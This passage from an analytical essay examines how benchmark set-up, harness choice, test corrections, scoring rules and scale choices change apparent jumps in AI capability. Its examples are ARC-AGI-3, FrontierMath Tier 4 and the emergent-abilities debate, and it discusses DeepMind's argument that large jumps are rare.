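The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features designed by the model's developer. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model can do with those features.

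How long the model was set to reason also mattered, but mostly in the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. A record series that accepts any harness and any setting would contain only the 99.9% score.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared this 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the gain from Sol to Astra was 55 points, not 92.

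Sol would also have done better with its developer's own features. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol scored higher when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. If the tripling applies to the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%, and Astra's lead over Sol, with both using such features, would be about 77 points rather than 92. The other 15 points or so would come from changing the harness. The remaining gain is still very large, and ARC Prize calls it a step change in capability.

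Changing the scale does not solve the problem, and near the maximum it can make it worse. On the log-odds scale that Erdil and Sevilla used for AI benchmarks, the difference between Sol and Astra in the Standard harness (7.8% to 62.7%) is 3.0, which is smaller than the 3.5 between two settings of the same model in the Provider Adapter (96.7% to 99.9%). When a model makes almost no errors, one or two mistakes can determine the size of a jump on any scale that magnifies differences between low error rates.

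Epoch AI changed the questions in FrontierMath Tier 4, its benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. The changelog, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, also records several earlier revisions. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as much room to reason but reran only a selection of recent, strong ones. In January 2026, it corrected the scores on two faulty problems.

Scores on the original problems had already been rising quickly. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Because of technical problems, Epoch ran this model by hand on the ChatGPT website, another change of set-up. The size of the jump also depends on the kind of record. The best single-run score rose by 12 points, but the share of problems that any model had ever solved rose by only 8, from 27% to 35%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*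 reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%.

*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

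If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set, and a model that solved 19 of the 31 sound problems would have scored 38%. On the corrected set of 43 problems, that model would score 44% if it solved only the same 19 sound problems, and 61% if it also solved the 12 repaired problems at the same rate as the sound ones. Correct answers to some faulty problems may have been accepted, so the real effect could be smaller.

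OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on Tier 4. Placing this directly after GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would show a rise of 60 points, but under the assumptions above, 6 to 23 of those points would come from correcting the test. Epoch also retested some older models on the corrected test. Their scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A catalog compiler should use these retests to build a separate series for the corrected problems and end the old series with the old problems.

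### Emergent abilities as a catalog of jumps

The best-known list of sudden jumps in language models measures them against model size rather than date. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. Performance stays at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some programming tasks as examples.

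A catalog of sudden jumps selects on the outcome, because it includes a task only if performance on it jumped, so its length does not show what share of tasks behave this way. Later reviews can inherit this selection. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gathered papers for one of its sections by searching Google Scholar for the phrase "Emergent Abilities" together with "Large Language model." Researchers who found steady improvement on a task would have had little reason to use the phrase "Emergent Abilities" unless they were taking part in the debate about emergence.

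Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that most of the possible cases of emergence were scored by either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match. Both scores are all-or-nothing, and exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is correct.

Exact match can create a jump. Suppose an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10.

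| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of an exact match | Average number of wrong parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The average number of mistakes falls steadily, while exact match stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced exact match with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement became smoother and easier to predict.

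For multiple-choice questions, they used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30%, one wrong answer 35% and two others 17.5% each. It picks the 35% answer and gets no credit. If a larger model gives the right answer 36%, that wrong answer 31% and the others 16.5% each, it gets full credit. The Brier score improves only from 0.67 to 0.56 (lower is better).

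The finding that most jumps used two kinds of score needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those scores. If most tasks use them, most jumps would involve them even if the scores had no effect. The experiment that rescored the same answers is better evidence because it compares each task with itself and does not depend on how anyone chose the list.

Researchers replying to Schaeffer argue that some jumps remain when the score is changed. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested models at intermediate stages of training on two broad sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. They plotted performance against *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of model size. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after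 the loss fell below a certain level. They concluded that an ability emerges at a tipping point in loss, and that using continuous scores cannot remove this tipping point.

This evidence answers the claim that all the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but it puts loss on the horizontal axis. Performance that jumps at a certain loss may still rise gradually with size, training time or calendar time, because the loss may be falling slowly when models reach that point. The 2025 survey also describes evidence that two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) favors judging each task separately, which seems right because the replies and the original criticism use different tasks.

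Another explanation is that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and that training them to follow instructions brings out further abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions this view and notes that some researchers call any ability "emergent" if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Such abilities may have appeared gradually, so someone compiling a catalog of jumps cannot count every paper about emergence as a report of one.

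### Google DeepMind's argument that large jumps are rare

In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used much of this evidence in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their safety strategy assumes that general AI capabilities will not jump far ahead as computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. It can tolerate sudden improvements only if they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

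For general capabilities, they rely on studies of how well small models predict the performance of larger ones. One study predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the larger model's computing power. Another extrapolated broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 points, so a larger model's score could still be a considerable surprise.

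For individual tasks, the researchers searched the literature on emergence for cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. They found only a few and described two: GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition that looked for things language models did badly. Both jumps involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in computing power, so models of intermediate size might have scored in between. The paper also cites a study by Ruan and colleagues, which revisited Wei's examples and predicted abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly.

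If a search that favors jumps still finds very few, that is better evidence that jumps are rare than the same result from a random sample of the same size. But the standard for counting a jump was hard to meet. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was 50 points or less, and a jump of 50 points could still matter. Flaws in a test can also make a score of 90% unreachable, as may have happened with the original FrontierMath Tier 4.

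The paper admits that Schaeffer's argument has a weakness for the paper's purposes. People usually care whether a computer program runs or a plan works, not how many characters are correct. A smooth score found only after the useful ability has jumped would not have helped anyone predict the jump. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of smooth scores may reflect "hindsight bias." A score chosen and published before the jump would be much better evidence that the jump was predictable.

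They also cite AI Impacts' search for historical discontinuities as evidence that large jumps are rare. That search measured jumps over calendar time, but the assumption they want to support is about progress relative to computing power, data and research effort. The paper says that AI systems doing their own research might cause a large jump over time without violating the assumption, because research effort would have surged too. AlphaGo may be a small example of the same effect, if Google's unusually large investment explains why it was ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' formula would count such a jump if it were large enough.

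The reverse can also happen, because a jump between two model sizes may be gradual over time. According to the paper, training compute grows fourfold each year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Suppose a benchmark score has been rising by 2 points a year and the tenfold increase adds 40 points. If a single new model brings the whole gain after 20 months, the discontinuity is about 18 years. If four models bring 10 points each at intervals of five months, the first discontinuity is 4.6 years, and the later ones are smaller once the faster gains become part of the earlier trend. The graph of performance against model size could be the same in both cases, but only the first case has a discontinuity of at least ten years.

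### Versions a catalog should publish

A compiler should decide in advance which version of a series to use for the count, and publish the other versions beside it so that readers can see whether the jump depends on that choice.

| Choice | Versions to publish | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Raw error, logarithm and inverse | AlexNet: 2.9, 4.1 or 5.7 years |
| Largest possible jump | Discontinuity that a perfect score would produce | ImageNet in 2012: 9.75 years on raw error |
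| Earlier trend | All results, then without each earlier result in turn | AlexNet without the 2010 winner: 0.2 years on raw error |
| Start | First published score, and the first score from a model that the builders did not use to select questions | Same model, hypothetical test: 0% or 7% |
| End | The jump itself, the date machines passed people, and the latest result | AlexNet's share of all progress: 80% if the series ends in 2012, 36% in 2017 |
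| Test set-up | A separate series for each harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Test version | Old and corrected questions, with older models retested | FrontierMath Tier 4, hypothetical model: 38% on the old set, 44% to 61% on the new one |
| Scoring rule | All-or-nothing and partial credit | Ten-part answer, 80% to 90% of parts right: exact match triples, mistakes halve |
| Horizontal axis | Release date and training compute | Same 40-point rise, hypothetical benchmark: 18 years in one release, under 5 years each in four |
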